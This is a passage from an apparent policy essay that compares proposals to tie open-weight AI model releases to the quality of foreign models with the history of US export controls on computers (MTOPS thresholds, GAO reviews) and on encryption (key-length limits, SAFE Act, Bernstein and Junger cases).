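The second criterion requires a source outside the United States, and Moonshot is one. Other American models would not count, so Anthropic's objection to the June order would have failed this test because it pointed to an OpenAI model. Even when the developer is Chinese, the model's origin can be unclear, since the company may have built it from an American model's weights or trained it on an American model's answers. A claim under Part 768 should address how far the foreign item depends on American technology.

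Quantity caused a lot of trouble with machines, but it is trivial for a model because copying a file costs almost nothing. The computers needed to run the model are now the scarce part. The Chinese army has plenty of them, but a small gang may not.

Nearly all of the dispute would be over the remaining criterion, comparable quality, and it would repeat the old quarrel over undefined terms. An engineer can measure the precision of a machine tool, and buyers agree on what precision means. Two language models have the same function and often a similar technical design, but one may be better at medical questions and the other at finding flaws in software. An agency can therefore choose tests on which the models score about the same if it wants to approve the release, or other tests if it wants to block it.

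The old definition offers some help because it required officials to compare every attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to prevent hacking, only hacking ability counts, and K3 is not comparable to the best American models at hacking. The 1985 amendments also let the Secretary consider cost. Under a rule with the same provision, officials could find that K3 was not equivalent to an American model that had the same scores but was much cheaper to run.

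A rule for AI would also have to choose between the 1979 and 1985 standards. Suppose a gang needs a model that scores 120 on a hacking test to break into hospital networks. The best Chinese open model scores 130, and an American developer wants to publish one that scores 150. Under the 1979 standard, the Chinese model is sufficient for that crime, so withholding the American one would not prevent it. Under the 1985 standard, the models are not comparable, so the control stays. The July cap, as reported, follows the 1985 standard. That choice is more cautious because the stronger model might make possible other crimes that need a score of 140, and nobody has a reliable list of such thresholds.

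The biggest difference between export controls and a rule for open weights is who receives the item. Under the old export test, officials asked whether a particular country could get the item, and under part 768 an item counts as available to a country that makes it. A secret Chinese model could therefore meet the first criterion for China even if no one else had access to it. If that model were as good as an American one, refusing to sell China the American model might achieve little. But publishing the American model's weights would also give them to ransomware gangs and terrorists who had never had access to the Chinese model, so a rule for open weights must count only published models.

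The old system also let officials correct mistakes and respond to changes in supply. They could free an item for some countries while controlling it for others, and they could restore a control if the foreign supply ended. Officials can do neither with published weights. The President's power to negotiate would also lose most of its usefulness. In the Cold War the supplier was often in an allied or neutral country, whose government could stop the next shipment. K3's supplier, Moonshot, is in the rival country, and even if Beijing agreed to restrain it, the agreement could affect only later models.

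## What happened when computers were decontrolled?

Between 1989 and 2001 the US government repeatedly raised the speed at which a computer needed an export licence, usually arguing that machines that fast were already widely available. In 1989 many of those machines came from foreign makers. By the late 1990s they were mostly American, and American firms had sold so many that officials doubted they could still keep track of them. A rival-indexed limit responds only to foreign supply, so it matters whether foreign or American supply led to each decision.

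### The personal computers of 1989

The IBM AT was an office computer with an Intel 80286 chip, and by the late 1980s many firms sold clones of it. On 18 July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that he was easing export controls on AT-class machines and other desktops such as the Apple Macintosh Plus, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989). American firms could sell them to non-communist countries without a special licence, and Mosbacher would recommend that CoCom also let its members sell them to the Soviet bloc.

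Mosbacher based his case on foreign supply. *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, from the physics publisher AIP, reported that he counted 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom. *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) named Taiwan, India, China and Brazil among the suppliers. The Commerce Department had evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling the machines inside the Soviet bloc. One of its officials said it would be "silly" to advise against American sales there (*Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

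Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected the next day. He said the decision gave the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess" and that he would have preferred to decontrol less sophisticated machines. Current and former Pentagon officials worried that many personal computers linked together could speed up Soviet research and improve military logistics. One former official pointed out that American forces in Europe used the Apple II to plan the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons.

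Cheney and Mosbacher could both have been partly right. The clones were evidently reaching the Soviet bloc, but a count of vendors and countries does not show how many machines arrived. A few thousand clones would have given Soviet laboratories some capability and left most of the army without it. But more supply was on the way. AIP described a British engineering firm's $450 million contract to build a plant in Soviet Armenia that could make 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. The British government had refused to submit the contract to CoCom.

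The Pentagon had argued against decontrol throughout an 18-month review. The Commerce Department needed the Pentagon's approval to change the policy formally, but not to issue a finding of foreign availability, so it issued a finding. President Bush backed Commerce Secretary Mosbacher.

The final order took effect on 15 August and went further than the July announcement. The United States had been the only one of CoCom's 17 members to oppose these sales, and some European governments wanted much more decontrolled. After a CoCom review, the order added laptops, which the Pentagon had insisted on excluding in July, and the IBM PS/2 Model 50. The July decision had stopped at the Model 30, which used the same 80286 chip but could not run software as sophisticated. Lachica described the additions as an apparent compromise among the allies. The limit rose within a month through bargaining, without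 any reported new evidence about foreign machines.

Some restrictions remained. Main memory could not exceed 39 megabits, or about 5 megabytes. Exporters had to ship complete systems to the Soviet bloc instead of loose components. Military versions of the portables and certain graphics workstations stayed under embargo, even workstations no more powerful than the desktops the order had decontrolled.

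This decision had the best evidence of foreign supply of any computer decision between 1989 and 2001, even though the foreign firms were copying American designs. Later events can't settle whether Cheney was right about the military effect, because the Soviet Union broke up within two and a half years.

### The 100-megaflop supercomputer

The government also had to decide which machines were powerful enough to need special safeguards. In 1984 it agreed on a plan with Japan, the other main producer, to control supercomputers. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the plan worked until the middle or late 1980s because the machines were hard to buy and use secretly. They were large, few in number and dependent on the maker's engineers.

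Manufacturers wanted an exact definition, and Congress included one in the same 1988 act that strengthened the foreign availability test. The act set the threshold at 160 megaflops, or 160 million floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in a format suited to scientific work. In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced this threshold with three, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, depending on the country of destination.

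The lowest control threshold was already out of date when the National Academies' computer experts reported in 1991. They cited forecasts that desktop computers would pass 100 megaflops that year, which would raise the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could handle. Ordinary technical progress, much of it American, was enough to make a rule meant for rare scientific machines cover office computers, even without foreign companies building anything.

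The experts proposed a moving threshold. They revived an idea from a 1988 report of controlling only the "n percent most powerful" computers, as measured by generally accepted benchmark tests. Suppose there are 1,000 scientific computers in the world and n is 5. The 50 fastest need special safeguards, and if the slowest of those runs at 400 megaflops, that is the threshold. A year later, laboratories have installed 200 new machines, all faster than 400 megaflops. The top 5 per cent is now the 60 fastest of 1,200, so the threshold rises without anyone amending the rule.

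The result depends heavily on which computers count. According to AIP, nearly 100 million personal computers were in use at the end of 1988. If all of them counted, the top 1 per cent would be a million machines, and an agency that could police only 300 would need to set n at 0.0003. The experts gave no value for n. Their threshold would also rise with progress anywhere, including in the United States, so the Soviet Union would have gained access to faster American computers each year even if no foreign firm had improved its own.

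Their second remedy was to give controls an expiry date, which would come sooner for cheaper products. Prices were falling fast enough to justify short periods for these products. The price per million instructions per second was about $10,000 for a Sun workstation in 1985 and less than $750 for its successor in 1990. Controls on most software would last five years because software changed more slowly. Controls on equipment for making computers would not expire, because the equipment stays useful for many years and helps a country build its own industry.

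### The commodity test

The third remedy was the checklist that would decontrol any hardware meeting six of eight conditions. The experts used the 80286 personal computer as their example, and the table shows which conditions it meets.

| Condition | The 80286 personal computer |
|---|---|
| At least 1 million units made worldwide | Well over 1 million |
| Price below $25,000 | Close to $1,000 in some cases |
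| Makers in at least two countries outside CoCom | Yes, including Taiwan and India |
| Wide distribution, such as chain stores or bulk sales | Many channels worldwide |
| Another product can do the same tasks | Yes, the clones were close substitutes |
| Volume below 1 cubic metre | Yes |
| Buyers need no special qualifications | Not discussed, but it was ordinary office equipment |
| No maintenance needed, or several firms offer it | Service widely available |

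The 80286 machine passes easily, but only one of the eight conditions requires foreign makers. A computer could fail that condition, meet the other seven and still count as a commodity. An American firm with no foreign competitors could therefore free its own product from controls by making a million cheap, small units and selling them through ordinary shops. The test measures whether a government can still control a product rather than whether a rival can supply it.

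CoCom had removed many commodity products from its list in June 1990, and the experts agreed with that decision. For faster machines, the US government kept writing fixed thresholds into its regulations and revising them from time to time, instead of adopting one that adjusted automatically.

### How MTOPS worked

In the early 1990s those numbers came to be in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation. (The bureau later took the name Bureau of Industry and Security.) An exporter first found the rate R at which each processing unit could work. For floating-point arithmetic this was the faster of its addition and multiplication rates:

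R = max(1 / t_add, 1 / t_mult)

Here t is the time for one operation in millionths of a second. The exporter then adjusted for word length, WL, which is the number of binary digits the unit handles at once:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

TP = R × L

TP is the unit's theoretical performance in MTOPS. A unit that does 400 million operations per second on 64-bit numbers has L = 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, so it scores 400 MTOPS. The same rate on 32-bit numbers gives L = 2/3 and a score of about 267.

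For a machine with several units, the exporter ranked them from fastest to slowest and added them with discounts:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + ... + Cn × TPn

The rules used a figure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), in which C was the weight given to each added unit's performance. When fast channels connected the units but they did not share memory, C was 0.75 for units 2 to 32, 0.60 for units 33 to 64, 0.45 for units 65 to 256, and 0.30 for the rest. Slower channels reduced C further. The weights were below 1 because processors working together lose time passing data to one another.

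A Pentium II desktop scored about 400 MTOPS in 1998. A machine that linked 24 processors of 400 MTOPS each with special hardware scored 400 + 23 × 0.75 × 400, or 7,300 MTOPS. But the rules did not allow exporters to add up the scores of computers joined by a local area network, the kind used in offices, so 24 desktops connected that way counted as separate computers of 400 MTOPS each. Under the 1996 rules, a buyer in China needed a licence for the single machine but not for the 24 desktops.

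How much this gap mattered depended on the task. Clusters do best on work that splits into independent pieces. At a Senate hearing in September 1998 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999), William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that volunteers had recently broken a 56-bit encryption code by getting thousands of computers to share the search. A GAO witness at the same hearing said that the slowest part of a cluster limits the rest, and that experts disagreed about how mature the technology was.

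Buyers could also make a single machine more powerful. Reinsch said that some systems were exported at below 1,000 or 2,000 MTOPS and could reach 5,000 or more once the owner added circuit boards. GAO asked government agencies for cases of countries of concern doing this illegally and received none, though an inspector from an embassy would probably not have noticed an upgrade.

In January 2001 the government cited clusters of personal computers as a reason for a large increase in the limit. Five years later it replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The unit is the weighted teraflop, and one teraflop is a trillion operations per second. The formula multiplies a processor's rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, the type found in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 if it is not. Mass-market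 chips therefore count for a third as much as specialised ones of the same speed, and the control falls more heavily on machines that are harder to find elsewhere.

### From 195 to 85,000 MTOPS

When President Clinton took office in 1993, a supercomputer was defined as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS. Computer makers had lobbied hard for relief, and that autumn the administration announced a new level of 2,000. But it needed Japan's agreement, and Japan had accepted only 1,500 when the rule appeared in February 1994. The Bureau of Export Administration noted that the United States was still seeking 2,000.

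A larger change followed in January 1996, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and Canada, could buy American computers of any speed without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea, Latin America and much of South-East Asia, needed a licence only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and buyers connected with the military or with weapons of mass destruction needed one above 2,000. Tier 4 was seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, that remained under a virtual embargo.

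The government justified the 7,000 figure by forecasting that such machines would be widely available in open international markets within two years. It chose 10,000 because many strategic uses began at that level. Later increases followed the same pattern, as the table shows for Tier 3.

| Date | Level for Tier 3, in MTOPS | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Wide availability expected within two years |
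| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, more than triple the old level for military ones | Industry pressure, as technology had outrun the limits |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for advance notice of a sale, whoever the buyer | "Widespread commercial availability" |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Wide availability, including clusters of personal computers |

The industry association CCIA gave the civilian figure for 1999, and RFE/RL's *Russia* (1999) described the pressure on Clinton and Congress. The reason for the 2000 increase is in the Federal Register (2000). In 2001 the government also abolished Tier 2 and moved its members into Tier 1. By November 2004 the general level for computer hardware was 190,000 (Federal Register, 2004).

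Between January 1996 and early 2001, the civilian limit for Tier 3 rose about twelvefold, doubling roughly every 17 months. Reinsch had put the doubling time for chips at 18 months, so over the whole period the fixed limits kept pace with the technology about as well as a moving threshold would have. But the limit stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose at least three times in about 18 months.

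### The weapons laboratories

Under the 1996 rules, exporters decided whether a buyer in Tier 3 was civilian. In 1997 it emerged that American computers had reached nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and Chinese research institutes with possible military links. In the best-documented case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. Reinsch correctly called the case an outright violation and not a gap in the rules, but the rules depended on the seller to recognise a weapons laboratory as a military customer.

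The evidence about China is weaker. GAO counted 77 high-performance computers that went there between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences and supposedly all to civilians. It did not examine how the buyers used them. Until June 1998, the Chinese government did not allow American officials to visit such machines after delivery. Even a visit would have confirmed only where a computer was, not how it was used, and the same machine could run both weather forecasts and weapons simulations.

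Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object and had to visit every such machine after delivery. Reinsch complained that the visits wasted money on buyers whom the manufacturer's own repair staff had seen two weeks earlier.

### The dispute over 4,000 MTOPS

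In September 1998 GAO examined the evidence for the 1996 change and found it thin. The government had relied mainly on a 1995 Stanford University study, whose principal author, Seymour Goodman, had also chaired the National Academies' group of computer experts. The study concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

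GAO objected that the study had no data on how many machines of each speed were in use. The study defined a computer as uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay, but it never estimated that cost. It listed factors such as size, price and number of units sold, but gave only vague cut-offs. For example, it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO's staff told the Senate that the authors admitted they had not met the terms of their own definition.

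The 2,000 MTOPS level for military buyers had even less justification. If nobody could control machines of 4,000 MTOPS, a licence requirement at 2,000 made little sense. Officials said they had chosen the lower figure to be cautious, but they had no documents to explain it and told GAO that the departments had kept no minutes of their meetings.

GAO also criticised the government for not asking what particular countries would do with the computers. The Stanford team was supposed to study this but lacked the data. In June 1998 the Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons uses. It found that India and Pakistan, which had tested nuclear devices the month before, might now make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because they had test results to feed into their simulations. So machines near the level that the Stanford team considered beyond control could still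 help a weapons programme.

GAO then applied the old legal test and looked for foreign suppliers. American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two of them had sold nothing to Tier 3 countries. A German company had made several sales to those countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. All three countries had controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

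Reinsch largely conceded this at the hearing. He said that GAO had probably given "the right answer to the wrong question", because foreign availability was an outdated test for computers. He thought the test should be whether a licence requirement could still keep a machine from a determined buyer. By then, American firms had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, and his staff had found machines above 2,000 for sale on websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel. He also argued that a weapons programme might need only four or five computers, perhaps ten, so it made no difference that China had no industry to rival IBM's. This argument fits the old test better than he suggested, because that test treated a quantity as sufficient if it met the country's military needs.

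GAO's figures support Reinsch on the numbers. American firms exported 3,967 high-performance computers in the 21 months to September 1997, and about 85 per cent of them were between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Nearly three-quarters went to Tier 1 countries, where buyers needed no licence. Germany and Britain did not enforce American rules on resale. GAO could not establish whether buyers had improperly passed any machines on, but a foreign weapons laboratory seeking a handful had thousands of possible sources. The Stanford forecast was therefore probably about right, though it had not been proved.

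Reinsch's argument about danger was less convincing. He pointed out that engineers had designed the tanks, missiles and nuclear bombs in the American arsenal on computers below 1,000 MTOPS, so faster machines were not a bottleneck for other countries. But the Defense Department listed high-performance computing as important for developing weapons of mass destruction. American designers could also test their bombs with real explosions, and simulation matters most to a country that cannot test freely.

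### Foreign supply and American mass production

Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, noticed that the government's argument was circular. He asked whether American companies' dominance of overseas sales meant that these computers could be widely available abroad only if the United States chose not to control them. GAO's witness agreed that they would not otherwise be available without restriction. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had similarly told GAO that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

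Foreign supply explains most of the 1989 decision. It also played a part in 1991, when CoCom reviewed its list and judged that the best computers available outside its member countries reached 26 MTOPS, according to Johnston. That estimate is the closest example in this history of the measurement a rival-indexed limit needs. During the same presidency, the American Electronics Association asked for a much higher licence-free ceiling of 210 MTOPS and was dissatisfied with what the government offered, Tech Monitor reported.

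From 1996 on, the United States loosened its controls mainly because of American mass production. Officials still cited wide availability, which sounds like the old test, but the widely available machines were largely American, and so were many of the chips in foreign ones. Reinsch thought this was reason enough to decontrol. He also predicted that if controls shut American firms out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European companies would start competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. The controls kept loosening, so nobody found out whether he was right.

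In 1998 American officials believed that China's best computers ran at about 2,500 MTOPS. If the United States had limited sales to China to that speed, the limit would have been 2,500 instead of 7,000. But China had also announced a computer of 13,000 MTOPS, which American officials could not confirm. Accepting that announcement would have raised the limit more than fivefold, to nearly double the 7,000 that critics already considered reckless. The Chinese machines also used American technology, so past American exports would have helped to set the limit.

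The argument from mass production does not apply to an unpublished AI model. Foreigners already had thousands of American computers when Reinsch defended the higher limits, and the Stanford study assumed that a new machine became impossible to control only after about two years of open sales. A closed model's weights have not left the developer's servers, so the government can call a restriction on it futile only by pointing to a comparable model that somebody else has published.

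## What happened when encryption was decontrolled?

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like a model's weights, it is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing. In 1992 American companies could easily export only weak encryption, but by January 2000 they could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer in the world. Throughout this period, exporters argued that foreigners already had strong encryption. The government lifted most of its limits but never formally accepted that argument.

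The limits on encryption existed to protect the US government's ability to eavesdrop. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and it learns much less from messages it can't decrypt.

### Key length

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. If the cipher has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one. At r keys per second, trying them all takes

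T = 2^n / r

so each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1996 a student at MIT attacked a 40-bit key with a single graphics computer costing $83,000, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it needed 15 days to try all 1.1 trillion, and it found the right one after 8. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,700 years. A 128-bit key would keep a billion such machines busy for about a million times the age of the universe.

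Key length suited regulators because it is a single number that roughly tracks what an eavesdropper has to spend. It also goes out of date predictably. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a key loses one bit's worth of protection in that time. A government that wanted to hold the cost of eavesdropping constant would have raised its limit at the same rate, taking 24 years to get from 40 bits to 56. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, looked for an analysis behind the actual 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise.

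A long key also adds little security if the program handles it badly. The maker of one Danish product could truthfully advertise that it used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit cipher, but the product had users type the key as eight ordinary characters. A user who typed eight lower-case letters was choosing among 26^8 keys, or about 209 billion. That is equivalent to a key of less than 38 bits, which is weaker than a 40-bit key.

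### From 40 bits to any length

Until late 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption as a munition. The arms export law, unlike the law for civilian goods, did not require officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. In 1992, after an agreement with software publishers, the government eased export controls on mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The table shows the later steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes in detail.

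| Date | What companies could export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | Only two approved ciphers |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, or any key length with key recovery | For 56 bits, a commitment to develop key recovery within two years |
| May 1997 | Any key length for financial transactions | One-time review |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products to nearly all countries; longer keys to banks, insurers, health bodies and online merchants in about 45 countries | One-time review, with no key-recovery commitment for 56 bits |
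| January 2000 | Any key length to private customers, and retail products to governments too | Technical review and reports on many sales; seven countries excluded |
| October 2000 | Almost any product to any customer in 23 countries, including the whole European Union | Notice to the Commerce Department |

The 1996 policy let companies export 56-bit encryption if they committed to developing key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. Business and privacy groups objected to outsiders holding keys, and foreign competitors told customers that all American encryption had a back door. In 1998 the administration stopped asking for the commitment. Volunteers had already broken a 56-bit code by then, so allowing 56-bit exports was a smaller concession than it had been in 1996.

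Even in 2000 the government kept some control. Companies had to submit products for review before the first export, and they could need a licence to sell strong products outside the retail category to a foreign government. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials reviewed 1,077 items with strong encryption between mid-January and the end of September 2000, and 65 per cent qualified as retail.

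While the United States loosened its own limits, it worked to tighten those of other suppliers. The rules of CoCom's successor, the 33-member Wassenaar Arrangement, let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the members agreed to lift controls on all encryption up to 56 bits but to control mass-market products above 64 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) called the change essential to "close loopholes". A government under pressure to match foreign supply can therefore try to reduce that supply instead. The United States could do so because most of the leading producers were in allied countries, but Chinese AI developers are not.

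### The fight over foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting encryption products in 1993, and its president took the results to Congress. By December 1997 the survey listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the foreign count to 805 products from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that allow longer keys than DES. In all, 512 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products.

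The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, but also asked on specialist mailing lists and read trade magazines. This is a reasonable way to learn what companies advertise, but not how many people used the products or how well they worked. Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average, but they offered this as a general impression from products that one of the research teams had bought or downloaded over the years. An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the work.

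Three years earlier, the National Research Council had found a weakness in the original survey: the surveyors had brochures for all of the more than 800 products then on their list, but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products themselves. The Council's committee read some of the brochures and manuals and described bad key handling in eight foreign products. One British program accepted a single-character key. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. It cited a magazine reviewer, not an expert in cryptography, who took less than two hours to open "protected" files from four of eight popular American programs.

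A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA concluded that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. It found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* repeated this view in early 1999 and added that American encryption was superior on the whole. It cited the same count of 656 foreign products that exporters used to argue the opposite. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, had already disputed the claim of superiority.

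Some of this disagreement came from confusing whether export controls hurt American companies with whether the controls were futile. The government's study found that customers could not judge a product's real strength and sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label. A badly built foreign product could therefore take sales from an American company, so a count of advertised products is decent evidence of commercial harm. But a foreign product makes an export control futile only if it keeps the NSA out, which depends on its quality. A Chinese developer's published test scores can cause the same confusion, because they may win customers whether or not the model can do what the scores suggest.

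The National Research Council thought that the use of encryption mattered more than its availability. In its view, two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be. Hundreds of thousands of people could probably have downloaded good encryption from the internet, but few did, because it came as a separate program. Very few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software, and American companies, which dominated that market, could not export strong versions. The council concluded that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption even though strong products were available abroad.

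How well the Council's argument applies to AI models depends on the kind of harm. The NSA picks out messages from huge volumes of mostly unencrypted traffic, so it loses most when everyone uses encryption routinely. In hacking or biology, a few skilled attackers with one copy of a model might do most of the damage, and they will put up with software that is awkward to use. The argument fits fraud and fake images better, because the number of users matters most for those harms.

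The controls also helped to create foreign competitors. A 1998 report by an advisory committee to the government, reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues, described Brokat, a German company founded about four years earlier. Brokat entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. It came to hold half of the European market for internet banking software, though encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue. If a limit is tied to what foreign suppliers offer, setting it strictly can therefore encourage the foreign products that later cause it to be raised. In the case of computers, by contrast, American exports had made the machines widely available.

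Nobody could reliably estimate the lost sales. The National Research Council could say only that the affected market was worth between several hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Executive Order 13026

*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), an executive order issued on 15 November 1996, set the terms for moving commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's list. On 30 December, the Federal Register (1996) published the rule that carried out the move. This would normally have made encryption subject to the statutory test of foreign availability, so the order exempted encryption from that test.

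The order rests on findings that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from abroad, and that officials could not subject questions of foreign availability to public disclosure or judicial review without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding a case, but did not have to base the decision on them.

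There is a respectable argument for each finding. The first follows if foreign equivalents exist but few people use them, as the National Research Council had described. For the second, suppose an exporter claims that a Swiss program is as strong as its own, and the NSA knows how to break the Swiss one. To rebut the claim in court, officials would have to reveal the flaw, and the program's users would switch to something else. If the NSA could not break the Swiss program, admitting that would tell foreign spies which program to use.

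Nobody outside the government could test the findings. An exporter could not refute the first finding by producing foreign equivalents, even 805 of them, because the finding already allowed for equivalents. The exporter would have to disprove the harm, and much of the relevant evidence was secret under the second finding. The Bureau of Export Administration kept quoting the order in its annual reports after the limits had largely gone. The same finding was compatible with a 56-bit limit and with no limit on key length, which suggests that it had little to do with where officials set the limit.

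The need for secrecy was also questionable. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council committee had security clearances, and they concluded that people could reasonably debate broad encryption policy without classified material, though they accepted that there were legitimate secrets in particular cases. Their conclusion weakens the case for keeping secret whether strong foreign products exist and how widely people use them. It does much less to weaken the case for keeping secret whether the NSA can break a given product. A cleared panel like theirs could have checked the secret evidence without publishing it.

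A rule that tied AI releases to Chinese models would raise the same problem. Detailed results from tests of hacking or biological knowledge can be dangerous to publish, so officials would have good reason to keep them secret. The companies bound by the limit could not then check it.

### Bills to force decontrol

In 1999 members of Congress tried to restore the test that the order had set aside. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act would have required the Secretary of Commerce to allow non-military exports of strong encryption if comparable encryption was commercially available from a foreign supplier "without effective restrictions". The Secretary would have had 15 days for a technical review. The bill gained 258 co-sponsors, well over half the House of Representatives.

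The Senate's PROTECT Act would have freed encryption products of up to 64 bits for export. Stronger products would have qualified if an advisory board found, and the Secretary agreed, that they were generally available or that a comparable product would soon be available abroad. Companies had asked for a test that counted future foreign products because they needed to plan their own before a rival was selling one. The President could have overruled the board on national security grounds, and no court could have reviewed that decision, so a senator who backed the bill oversimplified in telling a U.S. Senate hearing that it permitted "immediate exportability" whenever foreign products were equally strong.

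The House Armed Services Committee heavily rewrote the SAFE Act. Under its version, the President would set the maximum encryption strength that companies could export without a licence, and report it to Congress every 180 days. A board would advise on foreign products, and the Commerce Department would survey foreign markets at least every six months. This proposal comes closer than any other encryption proposal to the mechanics of a rival-indexed limit, because it required regular measurement and the President could never lower the limit. However, foreign supply would only have informed the President's choice, and the President could still have blocked any export on national security grounds.

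The administration opposed both original bills, and Congress passed neither. The House bill had come out of committee in five versions, two of which would have allowed strict controls.

### Published source code

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code (the form of a program that people write and read) for working encryption programs. The department allowed the book but not a floppy disk with the same code. The National Research Council saw some logic in this, because typing in the code is an extra step at which an adversary can make mistakes. But it also said that the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme.

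The internet made export controls on encryption harder to enforce. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a person could post encryption software on an American server if the directory's name changed every few minutes and a notice restricted the software to users in the United States and Canada. Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called PGP, which somebody else posted online. He was under criminal investigation from 1993 until January 1996, when the Justice Department closed the case without charges, long after the program had spread around the world.

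Three people took the government to court, and the Congressional Research Service followed their cases:

- Karn argued that the code on his disk was already widely available abroad. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against him and refused to examine the point, calling it a foreign policy dispute.
- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish a cipher of his own. In May 1999 an appeals court decided by two votes to one that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, they faced no firm deadlines, and applicants could not go to a judge.
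- Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. He lost in 1998, but in April 2000 another appeals court held that source code was protected and sent the case back. It said that courts should still consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it.

The Bernstein ruling seriously threatened the regulations as a whole, because the court declined to separate the source code provisions from the rest. But on 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. The administration had announced its general liberalisation two weeks earlier. The new rules loosened the controls on source code, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his on the web. The judges never issued a final ruling on the old rules. Under the new rules, commercial source code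 still needed case-by-case approval, and the October rules lifted that requirement only for the 23 favoured countries.

These cases give developers of open-weight models only limited support. The judges protected source code because cryptographers read it to exchange ideas. No person can read a model's billions of weights that way, so weights are more like object code, although researchers do study them. The American export rule of January 2025 excluded published weights from its controls, although no court had required it.

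### Why the limits fell

Electronic commerce best explains the order in which the limits fell. Banks got strong encryption first, followed by insurers, health bodies and online merchants, and then everyone else. Each group had money or private data to protect on the internet. None of these exemptions depended on whether a foreign company sold an equivalent product.

The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of online trade, which was one of the lobbyists' best arguments. The 258 co-sponsors of the SAFE Act showed the administration that Congress might act if it did not. Lobbying clearly affected the details of the rules. After companies and privacy groups criticised the draft in late 1999, the Commerce Department delayed the rules and issued them in January 2000 with broader exemptions for source code and retail products.

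The courts probably had the most influence on the rules for source code. The Bernstein ruling came four months before the September announcement and may have influenced it, but other judges had sided with the government, and officials had already been loosening the limits for three years.

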